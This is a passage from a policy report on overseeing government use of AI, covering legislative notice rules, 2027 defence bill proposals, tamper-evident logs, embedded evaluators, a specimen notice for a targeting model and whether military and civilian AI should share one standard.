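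A low refusal rate could mean that agencies bring only strong cases or that judges defer to them. The judge usually hears only the agency's side and relies on its file being accurate. The court approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

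The same design would work less well for military AI. No one can reverse a missile strike, whereas a judge can order an agency to destroy recordings. Judges are also used to deciding whether the facts justify suspecting someone, but reviewing an untested model means assessing how often it fails, so the reviewer would need a technical adviser with a security clearance. The deadline would still be useful, because an official who knows that an outsider will soon read the file has to write it in time.

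### Notice to legislators within 72 hours

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposed that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising offensive cyber weapons that can start an operation without human approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. The duty would not cover purely defensive tools. It would also not cover the loitering munition or the target-recognition model, unless legislators extended it beyond cyber operations.

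In a short notice, the government would confirm that it had identified who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm was excessive. It would also describe the intended targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would not receive the underlying evidence and could not stop the operation, but it could question in closed session the technical staff who had reviewed the system, and publish a redacted finding.

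The interviews are the most useful part. An official can easily write that "a proportionality assessment was conducted", but it is harder for three reviewers to give consistent answers about an assessment that none of them carried out. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this reasoning in classified oversight, and that legislators tend to neglect laborious inspection. With a dated notice, legislators at least know where to start.

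A government could evade the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it. The paper's remedy is to attach the duty to the authorisation, which must exist before anyone can lawfully use the weapon. A government could also call an offensive tool defensive, and the committee would then receive no notice to alert it to the mistake.

Most committees would need new powers before they could receive such a notice. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and concluded that only the American congressional intelligence committees might be legally able to receive one today, and only if it concerned an intelligence operation rather than a military one. Australian law bars its committee from reviewing particular operations, whether past, present or proposed. French law withholds information about ongoing operations and the instructions behind them. Germany's committee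 oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.

The count is slightly too strict on Britain. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee consider an ongoing operation if the prime minister asks it to or if the government volunteers the information. A British government could therefore send the notice under existing law, though the committee couldn't insist on it.

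Canada offers the best model for reform. A minister there can block a parliamentary review committee from examining an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but the minister must give reasons, and the committee can no longer be blocked once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would also require immediate notice, so that the file would already be outside the executive when the review began.

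The 72-hour proposal would be a modest change in the United States. The Defense Department must already notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers killing or capturing particular people. Section 395 of title 10 of the US Code sets the same deadline for sensitive military cyber operations, and the department must also brief the committees every quarter on its offensive cyber operations. But the 48 hours start only after the operation, whereas the proposed 72 hours would start when officials authorise the weapon. The proposal would also let the committee question the staff who reviewed the weapon.

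### Proposals for the 2027 defence act

The US Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law and require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, according to Arms Control Today. It would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The House committee's version had its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

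None of this was law by 8 December 2026. A vote to open debate on the Senate's bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the House bill and its own June draft. Negotiators could change or drop the AI rules, and both houses still had to pass the result.

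The committee drew on several bills that show in more detail how review might work. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Mark Kelly, would require records good enough to reconstruct an attack afterwards, including what the operators did. Staff would report every case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The defence committees would get a classified briefing on trends twice a year.

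Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and the witnesses survive. Kelly modelled the repository on aviation safety reporting, and the bill would let operators raise concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal. But the committees could make the department fix a problem only by passing a law or withholding money. A unit could also keep an error out of the repository by deciding that it was normal. For example, if an analyst corrected the target-recognition model after it marked a bus as hostile, a tired crew might not think to report the error.

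Kelly's bill would also let an official inside the department, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, block fully unsupervised autonomous weapons. No such weapon could be fielded until the director had certified it, and testers would have to retest it after any significant software update. This rule might not cover the Army's munition if the department argued that an operator still supervised it. The director's office would also need enough staff to do this work. Its staff is already much reduced, and Arms Control Today reported that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

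U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require the department to tell the Armed Services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of "high-consequence" AI. High-consequence AI includes software that recommends targets, so the target-recognition model would be covered whether or not it was part of a weapon. In extraordinary circumstances, the department could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment, but it would have to explain why the notice was late.

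The emergency exception delays only the notice. The same section requires a senior official to confirm in writing, before deployment, that testing and legal review are complete, with no waiver for urgency. The official has some discretion, since each step need only be complete "as appropriate to the application". The word "category" leaves a wider gap, because once the department had notified Congress of target-recognition software in general, it could introduce a retrained and untested version without another notice.

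Gillibrand's bill would also require a company providing an advanced model to tell the department about stolen model weights or poisoned training data within 72 hours, and about a serious vulnerability or newly discovered dangerous behaviour within seven days. The department would then have seven days to tell the committees. If the company found that its model marked ambulances as hostile, legislators might hear about it within two weeks, but only if the company judged the fault serious enough to report.

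### A board with security clearances

Legislators have little time and few technical staff. In *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024), Laperruque, who works at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, proposed a permanent board to oversee AI in national security. The board would be bipartisan and independent but part of the executive branch. Its members and staff would hold security clearances and have access to every national security use of AI. Just Security had called for a similar body.

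The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the model for this kind of review. In 2014 it reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had produced no meaningful counterterrorism benefit, contrary to what the programme's defenders had claimed. Congress ended the programme the next year. The board's later work on another surveillance law led the government to declassify hundreds of facts. An AI board could do the same for a secret system by comparing what an agency promised with how the system performed.

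The board would need a list of the systems in use, their impact assessments and their test results. If an agency left a system off the list, the board might never learn about it. The board could recommend changes but not order them, so its influence would depend on Congress and the press. A president could also disable it by removing its members, as happened to the privacy board in 2025. Placing the new board under Congress, alongside the Government Accountability Office, would prevent this, though agencies might then resist handing over their most sensitive files.

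### Expiry dates, sealed logs and delayed publication

An expiry date ends a permission without anyone having to order a stop. It requires only a waiver with a name and a date on it, and an official who wants to continue past that date must make the case again. The British urgent warrant works this way, as did waivers under the rescinded 2024 framework.

An agency can get around a waiver's expiry date by renewing the waiver automatically, or by giving the model a new version number and signing a new waiver. A stricter rule would treat all versions of a model as one system and require someone outside the programme to approve the second waiver. That person should see evidence gathered since the first waiver, such as results from the test that was missing when it was signed. One military objection is that a unit could lose a useful tool in the middle of a battle. The expiry date should therefore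 end the legal permission without switching off the software, and the unit should get enough warning to apply for a renewal or return to its old method.

Reviewers also need to know that nobody has rewritten the record since an accident. A tamper-evident log does this with a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint. Each new entry, e, is combined with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

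fingerprint(n) = hash(fingerprint(n − 1), e(n))

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The unit could send the latest fingerprint to a congressional committee every night. The committee would learn nothing about the contents, because nobody can feasibly turn a fingerprint back into the text. A year later, an examiner with clearance could recalculate the fingerprint from the full log and compare it with the committee's copy. Each entry should include a secret random number, because otherwise an enemy who obtained the fingerprint could test guesses such as "no strikes today".

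For the target-recognition model, the log would record the model version, the picture, the mark the model drew, what the analyst did and when. In Minab, such a log could have preserved what the planners' screens showed about the building's age and use. An intact log does not give the examiner power to order anything, and it does not prove that its entries are true. A unit can switch the log off, leave out an event or enter a false reason before the nightly deposit. Numbered entries and automatic recording make gaps easier to see, but a failed radio link can cause gaps in an honest unit's log too.

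Delayed publication lets the public review the documents too. Laperruque proposed mandatory declassification reviews of impact assessments, legal analyses and evaluations of how well AI systems work, with an unclassified summary whenever heavy redactions made a document hard to follow. Significant opinions of the FISA court have gone through a similar process since 2015. The department would need to keep the full document and record a reason for each deletion. Readers could then complain, vote or sue, but they couldn't order the department to do anything.

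The publication date should be fixed before anyone knows whether the findings will be favourable. Otherwise officials can wait for a convenient moment, as they reportedly planned to do with the Minab findings. They could still evade a fixed date by extending the classification, so an extension should require approval from outside the command concerned. Congress may act on the operational test office's annual reports, which the office had taken off its website. The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the office and the availability of these reports.

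### Evaluators inside AI companies

All these designs would work better if somebody independent were already on site. In late 2026, two AI companies gave outsiders access on terms that governments could study. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as Anthropic employees. The company compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

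In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

Anthropic's terms are the better starting point for a military examiner because they begin with broad access. A scope agreed in advance suits a planned study but may leave out a system used in an emergency. A requested delay of two months may do little harm to a study of a commercial model, but it could hold back an examiner's warning about a munition until the unit had used its whole supply.

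Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR has access because a company agreed to it. Resident military examiners would need a statutory right of entry and an employer outside the department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors at American power plants after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. That risk would be much greater for an examiner who shares a base with a combat unit.

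Redaction is harder still. A requirement to keep redactions "narrow" limits what a company can remove to protect trade secrets, but the Defense Department could classify almost everything in a report on a weapon. There should therefore be two versions of the report. The defence committees should get the full one, with no cuts and no delay, and the department should be able to redact only the public one. The department should have a deadline for doing so, perhaps 30 days, and the published version should state how many passages it removed. The examiner should also be able to tell the committees that a redaction hides a mistake and not a secret. The executive would still decide what to release, but someone with the full text could contest that decision.

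### A specimen notification

The invented notice below covers the combat unit's target-recognition model, 48 hours after its first use. It is based on the list in Gillibrand's bill, with lines added for the skipped check, the expiry date, the log and the early results. The example is set under a law that allows testing to be waived, which the bill does not.

The public version gives the total number of trials and flights but leaves out how the tests were divided between open country and towns, because an enemy who learned that few tests took place in towns would move its vehicles into one.

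| Item | Told to the Armed Services committees | Told to the public |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 7 of a model that marks vehicles in drone video as hostile. Analysts decide what to report to commanders | AI software that helps analysts identify military vehicles |
| Place and purpose | Named brigade and sector; finding mobile rocket launchers | Current combat operations |
| Reason for urgency | New enemy netting hides launchers from version 6. Rockets killed 11 soldiers last week | The previous version no longer met an urgent need to protect troops |
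| Check skipped | Operational testing in towns | Part of operational testing |
| Testing done | 300 vehicles from ten flights, no errors: 285 in open country and 15 in towns. The failure rate in towns could be 18% or higher. The Army ran the test; two earlier versions failed | 300 trials from ten flights. The Army ran the test, with no outside tester |
| Known weaknesses | May confuse buses and fuel lorries with launchers; unreliable in heavy dust | Withheld until the delayed release |
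| Safeguards | No use within two kilometres of a town. Two analysts must confirm each mark. If the model fails, analysts search the video themselves | Use is restricted by area, and people must confirm each identification |
| Responsible officials | The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved the use; the named brigade commander can stop it | The Vice Chairman approved the use |
| First 48 hours | 412 marks, of which analysts rejected 19. Six strikes followed; nobody has yet inspected the sites | Results withheld. The Army must report any suspected civilian harm to the committees within 48 hours |
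| Expiry | 30 days after first use. Renewal needs approval from outside the Army and 285 more independent trials in towns | 30 days after first use; renewal needs outside approval and more testing |
| Records | Full log held by the brigade; the committees receive its fingerprint each night | A log exists, and a cleared examiner will check it |
| Next release | Examiner's full report within 60 days | Redacted report within 90 days, and a declassification review after one year |

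## Should one standard cover both?

A flood agency could also fill in most of that notice, naming a model, a skipped test, a responsible official and an expiry date as the brigade did, and it could publish nearly all of its answers. Lawyers, officials and campaigners disagree about how much else military and civilian rules should have in common, and whether the same rules should bind every government user of AI.

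### Three positions

Just Security argued for one baseline across the federal government, with exceptions only where an agency could justify them publicly. It pointed out that national security agencies use AI on people in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had agreed to pay researchers $3.4 million for software to score social media accounts for sympathy with terrorism. In 2017 the department's inspector general criticised five pilot programmes for monitoring social media because the department had not measured whether they worked, which it could have done in secret.

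Viveros Álvarez (2026), in *Piercing the Veil*, reached a similar conclusion from the way companies develop AI. Most AI starts as a civilian product that armies later adapt, so a developer facing two sets of rules can choose the easier one. Viveros Álvarez, who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, would ban some uses everywhere, regulate the rest according to risk and have a global body enforce both the bans and the regulations. Her list of bans would be hard to apply to everyone because it includes generative AI in any safety-critical system. That would arguably stop an emergency dispatcher from using a language model to summarise calls, however well the agency had tested it.

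Supporters of separate military rules disagree about whether those rules should be stricter or looser than civilian ones. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argued that the governance of military AI "cannot simply mirror civilian models", because civilian rules rely on pressures that armies barely feel. A company that rushes out a bad hiring tool may lose customers and face lawsuits, but when an army rushes out a bad targeting tool, foreign civilians suffer much of the harm and secrecy hides the mistake. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, therefore wants legal requirements to apply during design and stronger review before use.

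The strategist Kenneth Payne has argued that AI could give an adversary such an advantage that the most responsible course may be to add nothing to existing law, according to *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (Rosen, 2024). The EU's lawmakers kept defence separate because they considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" (Recital 24, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

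The remaining position is that civilian and military agencies should meet a common minimum through different procedures. NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, nominally takes this position. It requires a policy for national security systems that will "maximize consistency" with civilian requirements such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". It does not define "appropriate", so OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems decide how much of the minimum applies. EPIC objected that NSPM-11 itself does not replace the framework for protecting rights that it rescinded.

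CEPS, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European version that would apply the AI Act's risk tiers to military and dual-use AI. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, Cheverton (2025) wanted armed forces to share technical standards and assurance tools with civilian industry as far as possible, mostly to save money and help equipment work together. The Atlantic Council published the paper, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored it.

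Britain already takes this approach to health and safety. Where the law exempts its armed forces, the Ministry of Defence promises internal rules with results at least as good as the law would require, so far as is reasonably practicable. Such rules work only if someone enforces them. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An inquiry found that the aircraft's safety assessment was full of errors, and in 2010 the ministry set up its own authority to regulate military flying, separate from the people who operate the aircraft.

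### Shared models, different conditions

A model can have the same fault in military and civilian use. One trained mostly on pictures taken in clear weather will probably perform poorly in smoke over a battlefield and in rain over a flooded town. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warned that military systems built on civilian models may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Government users therefore have good reason to tell each other about faults. The paper still called for separate rules for AI weapons, partly because unpredictable outputs could escalate a conflict.

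In war, an enemy will try to fool the model, a problem that flood responders don't face. Armies also have more trouble checking whether the model was right. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. If analysts make that kind of mistake when they label test pictures, a model that repeats it will be scored as correct.

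A fairly cheap experiment could measure how much the two uses have in common. Testers would show one model flood pictures and battlefield pictures with the same 20 difficulties, such as low sun, smoke or half-hidden objects, and rank the difficulties for each set by how many errors they caused. The more similar the two rankings, the more an army could learn from a civilian test about where to look for faults. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for a model that both armies and civilian agencies use, so the argument rests mostly on engineering judgement.

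### Exclusions that spread

Critics of military exclusions worry about what happens when governments use the technology domestically. In an interview for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi said that governments routinely use tools built to detect terrorism on street activists. The AI Act applies once an agency puts a military system to civilian use, but Ajanovic argued that this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or what assumptions went into the design.

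A narrower definition of the excluded field might help. Irion (2026) proposed in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that national security exceptions in international law be tied to national defence and withheld from wars of aggression. Under that rule, a government could not easily use the exception for screening migrants or watching protesters. But the definition would control only the legal exemption. A police force could still obtain a model trained on secret battlefield data, and someone would have to check the model again.

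A tighter definition of defence would still leave some special rules in place. The AI Act gives police and migration authorities some exemptions of their own, which one critic described to Computer Weekly as a "separate parallel framework". A border agency that could no longer claim the military exclusion might still face lighter duties than a hospital.

To settle the argument, researchers would need a list of systems that had moved from military to civilian use, with the date of each move and the tests that followed it. They could then compare countries with broad exclusions to those with narrow ones. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track AI funded by the European Defence Fund after a project ends. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar carve-outs for defence and national security in many of the jurisdictions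 it covered. It left military rules out of its count because outsiders can't distinguish an unpublished rule from the absence of one. The existing examples show that exclusions can spread, but there are too few to estimate how often they do or to determine whether better drafting prevents it.

### What a delay costs

In October 2026 a spokesperson for the Defense Department's counter-drone task force told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The usual reply is that an agency can act first and seek approval afterwards. Whether that is safe depends on how quickly someone would notice a mistake.

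Suppose a test takes T days and would catch any serious fault. A good model saves b lives a day compared with the old method. A faulty one costs h lives a day for D days, until someone notices. If the chance of a fault is q, waiting for the test costs (1 − q) × b × T lives on average, and using the model without any test costs q × h × D. Skipping the test is the better choice only if

D < (1 − q) × b × T / (q × h)

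Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being faulty, and testing it takes five days. It saves one life a day if it works and causes one death a day if it is faulty. Using it without testing is then better on average only if users would notice a fault within 20 days. Flood crews sent to undamaged houses would notice within a day or two, so the agency should use the model at once. A brigade that strikes vehicles from the air might not notice for months, so it should test first, even though its emergency may look more pressing.

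The case for late approval is weaker when a mistake could kill more people. If the brigade ran the five-day test while already using the model, it would find any fault by day five and lose one life on average, compared with four if it waited. Postponing the test would then be better than either waiting for it or waiving it. But if a faulty model killed ten people a day, the same plan would lose ten lives on average, and the brigade should finish the test first.

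A signature or a notice to a committee takes hours, and experience with urgent wiretaps suggests that agencies can act quickly when they know a judge will review the case later. That experience is much weaker evidence about testing, which can take weeks. To assess delays, researchers would need the date of each request, approval and first use, along with what happened to people in between. Agencies have most of those dates but publish few. GAO found that testers often get the blame for delays that began with bad planning, which is a reason to ask for the dates before accepting either side's account.

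### Where the law of war stops

Rosen largely accepts that existing law is enough to govern the use of AI in attacks, but she objects that much military AI does not fire weapons. The treaty duty to review new weapons does not necessarily cover software that only advises a commander, and the law of war is poorly suited to intelligence work that only contributes to an operation. She argues that the stricter protections of human rights law should apply outside armed conflict. The voluntary declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries have endorsed covers only their "military organizations", so the CIA could help choose a target without following it.

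The law of war also judges attacks one at a time. Sullivan notes that AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, about 730 times the old rate. Some civilian deaths may be legally proportionate in each attack on a lawful target, so total civilian deaths can rise steeply even if every strike is lawful. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem either, so it is a reason for military rules to go beyond the civilian ones.

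Defence ministries do have other rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for military systems. A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution also recognised that international law applies at every stage of military AI, from research to review after use, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. But a general principle does not specify how many trials a buyer should demand or whether an update requires a new legal review.

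The treaties contain no schedule for testing software or approving updates, which settles part of this dispute. It is harder to establish whether ministries fill that gap in practice. That would require a sample of their legal reviews, including what lawyers did after each major update and whether they ever stopped an update. Governments publish very few such reviews, so outsiders can compare the rules far better than compliance with them.

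### Commanders who answer to voters

The democratic argument for relying on the chain of command is that an elected president leads it, while an outside examiner would be unelected. The White House describes the chain as running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter" in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that keeping humans responsible is the right way to govern military AI, and that experts from both parties have supported this approach for years.

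Voters can hold a president responsible only for what they find out. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found that the memorandum's language on accountability is strong but its enforcement is weak, with no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty for the bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance. *All Lawful Use*, published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, raised a related problem with autonomous weapons. The department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgement is "appropriate", and it can rewrite its own policy.

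Horowitz accepts that accountability through commanders works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. His colleague Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wanted Congress to set the limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed but warned lawmakers against a rule broad enough to block ordinary defence uses such as spotting security breaches. Congress is elected too, so limiting commanders by law would be no less democratic than the commanders' own authority.

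The central factual question is how many serious errors never come to light. Comparing two separately compiled lists of incidents can give a rough estimate. Suppose a military inquiry finds 40 incidents, journalists find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The journalists found 12 of the military's 40, or 30%. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.3, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 incidents, so about 42 are on neither list.

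The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If journalists and officers both tend to notice the largest disasters, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Outside groups such as Airwars have compiled long lists of civilian harm, but the military rarely discloses whether it used AI in a strike, so nobody outside the government can yet make this estimate for errors involving AI.

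### A standard that sinks

A single standard could also end up only as strict as the armed forces will accept. Early in 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, drafted a contract clause for AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Reuters' *US issues strict AI guidelines as Anthropic dispute continues* described these as rules for civilian contracts that followed the Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic. The clause would have extended a demand that began in the military to civilian agencies, including those that run benefits and disaster relief.

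Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about putting the clause into all future AI contracts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the draft had also faced substantial pushback from industry. In June GSA removed both the broad licence and the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The new draft limited the government to the work described in each contract.

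GSA then issued a clause for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to Robles (2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), the clause had a starting date of 19 October and included some changes industry groups had requested.

The episode is imperfect evidence because the clause governed what suppliers could refuse, not what agencies had to test. But it suggests that military demands can weaken civilian rules and that an open comment period can help strengthen them again. Flood victims lack the lawyers that companies had and have no products the government wants, and a classified annex has no public comment period. Homeland Security is a second warning because it put civilian and security systems under one directive and later let a single official waive any part of it.

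Civilian rules can also affect armed forces. CNAS, a Washington think tank, predicted in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024) that the Act would do so despite excluding military uses, because the technology serves both civilian and military markets. CNAS saw this as a drawback. Cheverton likewise warned that rules for general-purpose AI could change what armies are able to buy. But if suppliers keep better test records to satisfy a civilian regulator, an army might get those records with the product.

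A proper test would compare several merged rules with similar rules that stayed separate, over some years before and after the mergers, but governments have merged too few rules for that. One contract clause and one department's directive make the danger credible but don't show how likely it is.

### Four meanings of one standard

People who argue about one standard may mean different things by it. They may mean the same duties, such as requiring every agency to test a model and record who accepted the risk. They may mean the same approver, so that an army and a flood agency would both need an outside regulator's agreement to skip the test. They may mean the same evidence, so that both would have to show similar proof, such as 300 independent trials. Or they may mean the same publicity, so that outsiders would get the same documents from both at the same time.

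A person can accept some of these and reject others. A general might accept the same duty to test every model but reject the same approver, refusing to let a civilian regulator delay an attack. Cheverton supports shared technical standards, which concern evidence, but that does not commit her to the same publicity. She warns that a registry listing the commercial models behind military tools could help an enemy who got access to it.

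Just Security's baseline would require the same duties and published exceptions in both fields, but it would not require the same official to approve a missile and a benefits system. Sullivan's argument points towards stricter evidence requirements for military AI, because the pressures that correct civilian mistakes are weaker there. Viveros Álvarez comes closest to wanting the same approver for both, because the global body she proposes would enforce the rules in both fields.

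Each of the four can match or differ, so the question has 16 possible answers rather than two. Some combinations make little sense. For example, if the duties differ completely, it would be difficult for both agencies to publish the same documents, because one might never have had to write them.

### One model for survivors and targets

The US military uses the same software for war and disaster relief. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to work out where people needed water and medical supplies. Maven had also identified targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, according to National Guard Magazine's *AI & Domestic Response* (2025). DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* reported that officials declined to give specific measures of success. The operation therefore shows that the military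 can use one system for both purposes, but not how well Maven worked for disaster relief.

Now imagine one image-recognition model that scans drone video. A flood agency uses it to find survivors, and a brigade uses it to nominate targets, which means suggesting them to an analyst. For each shape, the model gives a probability p that it is what the user is looking for. Let W be the cost of acting on a wrong mark and M the cost of ignoring a right one. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

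p > W / (W + M)

If missing a survivor is 99 times as bad as sending a boat for nothing, crews should check every mark that has more than a 1% chance of being a survivor. If striking the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as letting a rocket launcher escape, nobody should consider a strike unless the vehicle is at least 90% likely to be a launcher. Even then, the law of war requires further checks.

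At the low setting, the model might scan 10,000 roofs with people on 100 of them, find 95 of those and raise 900 false alarms. Fewer than one in ten of the roofs it flagged would have people on them. Rescuers could manage, because a second drone can check a roof in minutes. The same result would be disastrous for a brigade. Both users should therefore have to test the model, but they should not have the same pass mark.

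The users may also want opposite changes to the model. If the developer retrains it to give the brigade fewer false alarms, it may start to miss survivors, so each user needs to test the new version on its own pictures.

| Duty | Should the two uses match? | Flood survivors | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an official who accepts the risk | Yes, but not the same official | The agency's chief AI officer | A senior officer outside the unit |
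| Test in realistic conditions | Yes, but the timing may differ | May finish during use if crews would soon notice faults | Before use, unless a fault would do little harm before someone found it |
| Meet a pass mark | No | Few missed people | Very few wrong marks, with separate results for towns and decoys |
| Have an outsider check the test | Yes | Any qualified reviewer | A reviewer with a security clearance |
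| Retest after an update | Yes | On flood pictures | On battlefield pictures |
| Keep a log and set an expiry date | Yes | The log can mostly be public later | The log stays secret, but an examiner can read it |
| Report a skipped check outside the agency by a deadline | Yes | To the budget office and the public | To legislators, with a shorter public notice |
| Let affected people object | No | Residents can report a missed house at once | Nobody can warn a target, so a second analyst checks beforehand and an inquiry follows any suspected error |
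| Publish weaknesses | No | Promptly | After a delay, if an enemy could exploit them |

A further duty would require the two users to warn each other about faults in the model. If the flood agency discovers that the model overlooks people under tarpaulins, the brigade needs to know quickly, because the same fault could cause it to miss civilians beside a target. If the brigade discovers the fault first, through a secret sensor, it could still warn the agency not to rely on that version near tarpaulins, without explaining how it knew. NSPM-11 orders exchanges of data and models for purposes common to national security agencies, but it does not extend them to a civilian flood service.
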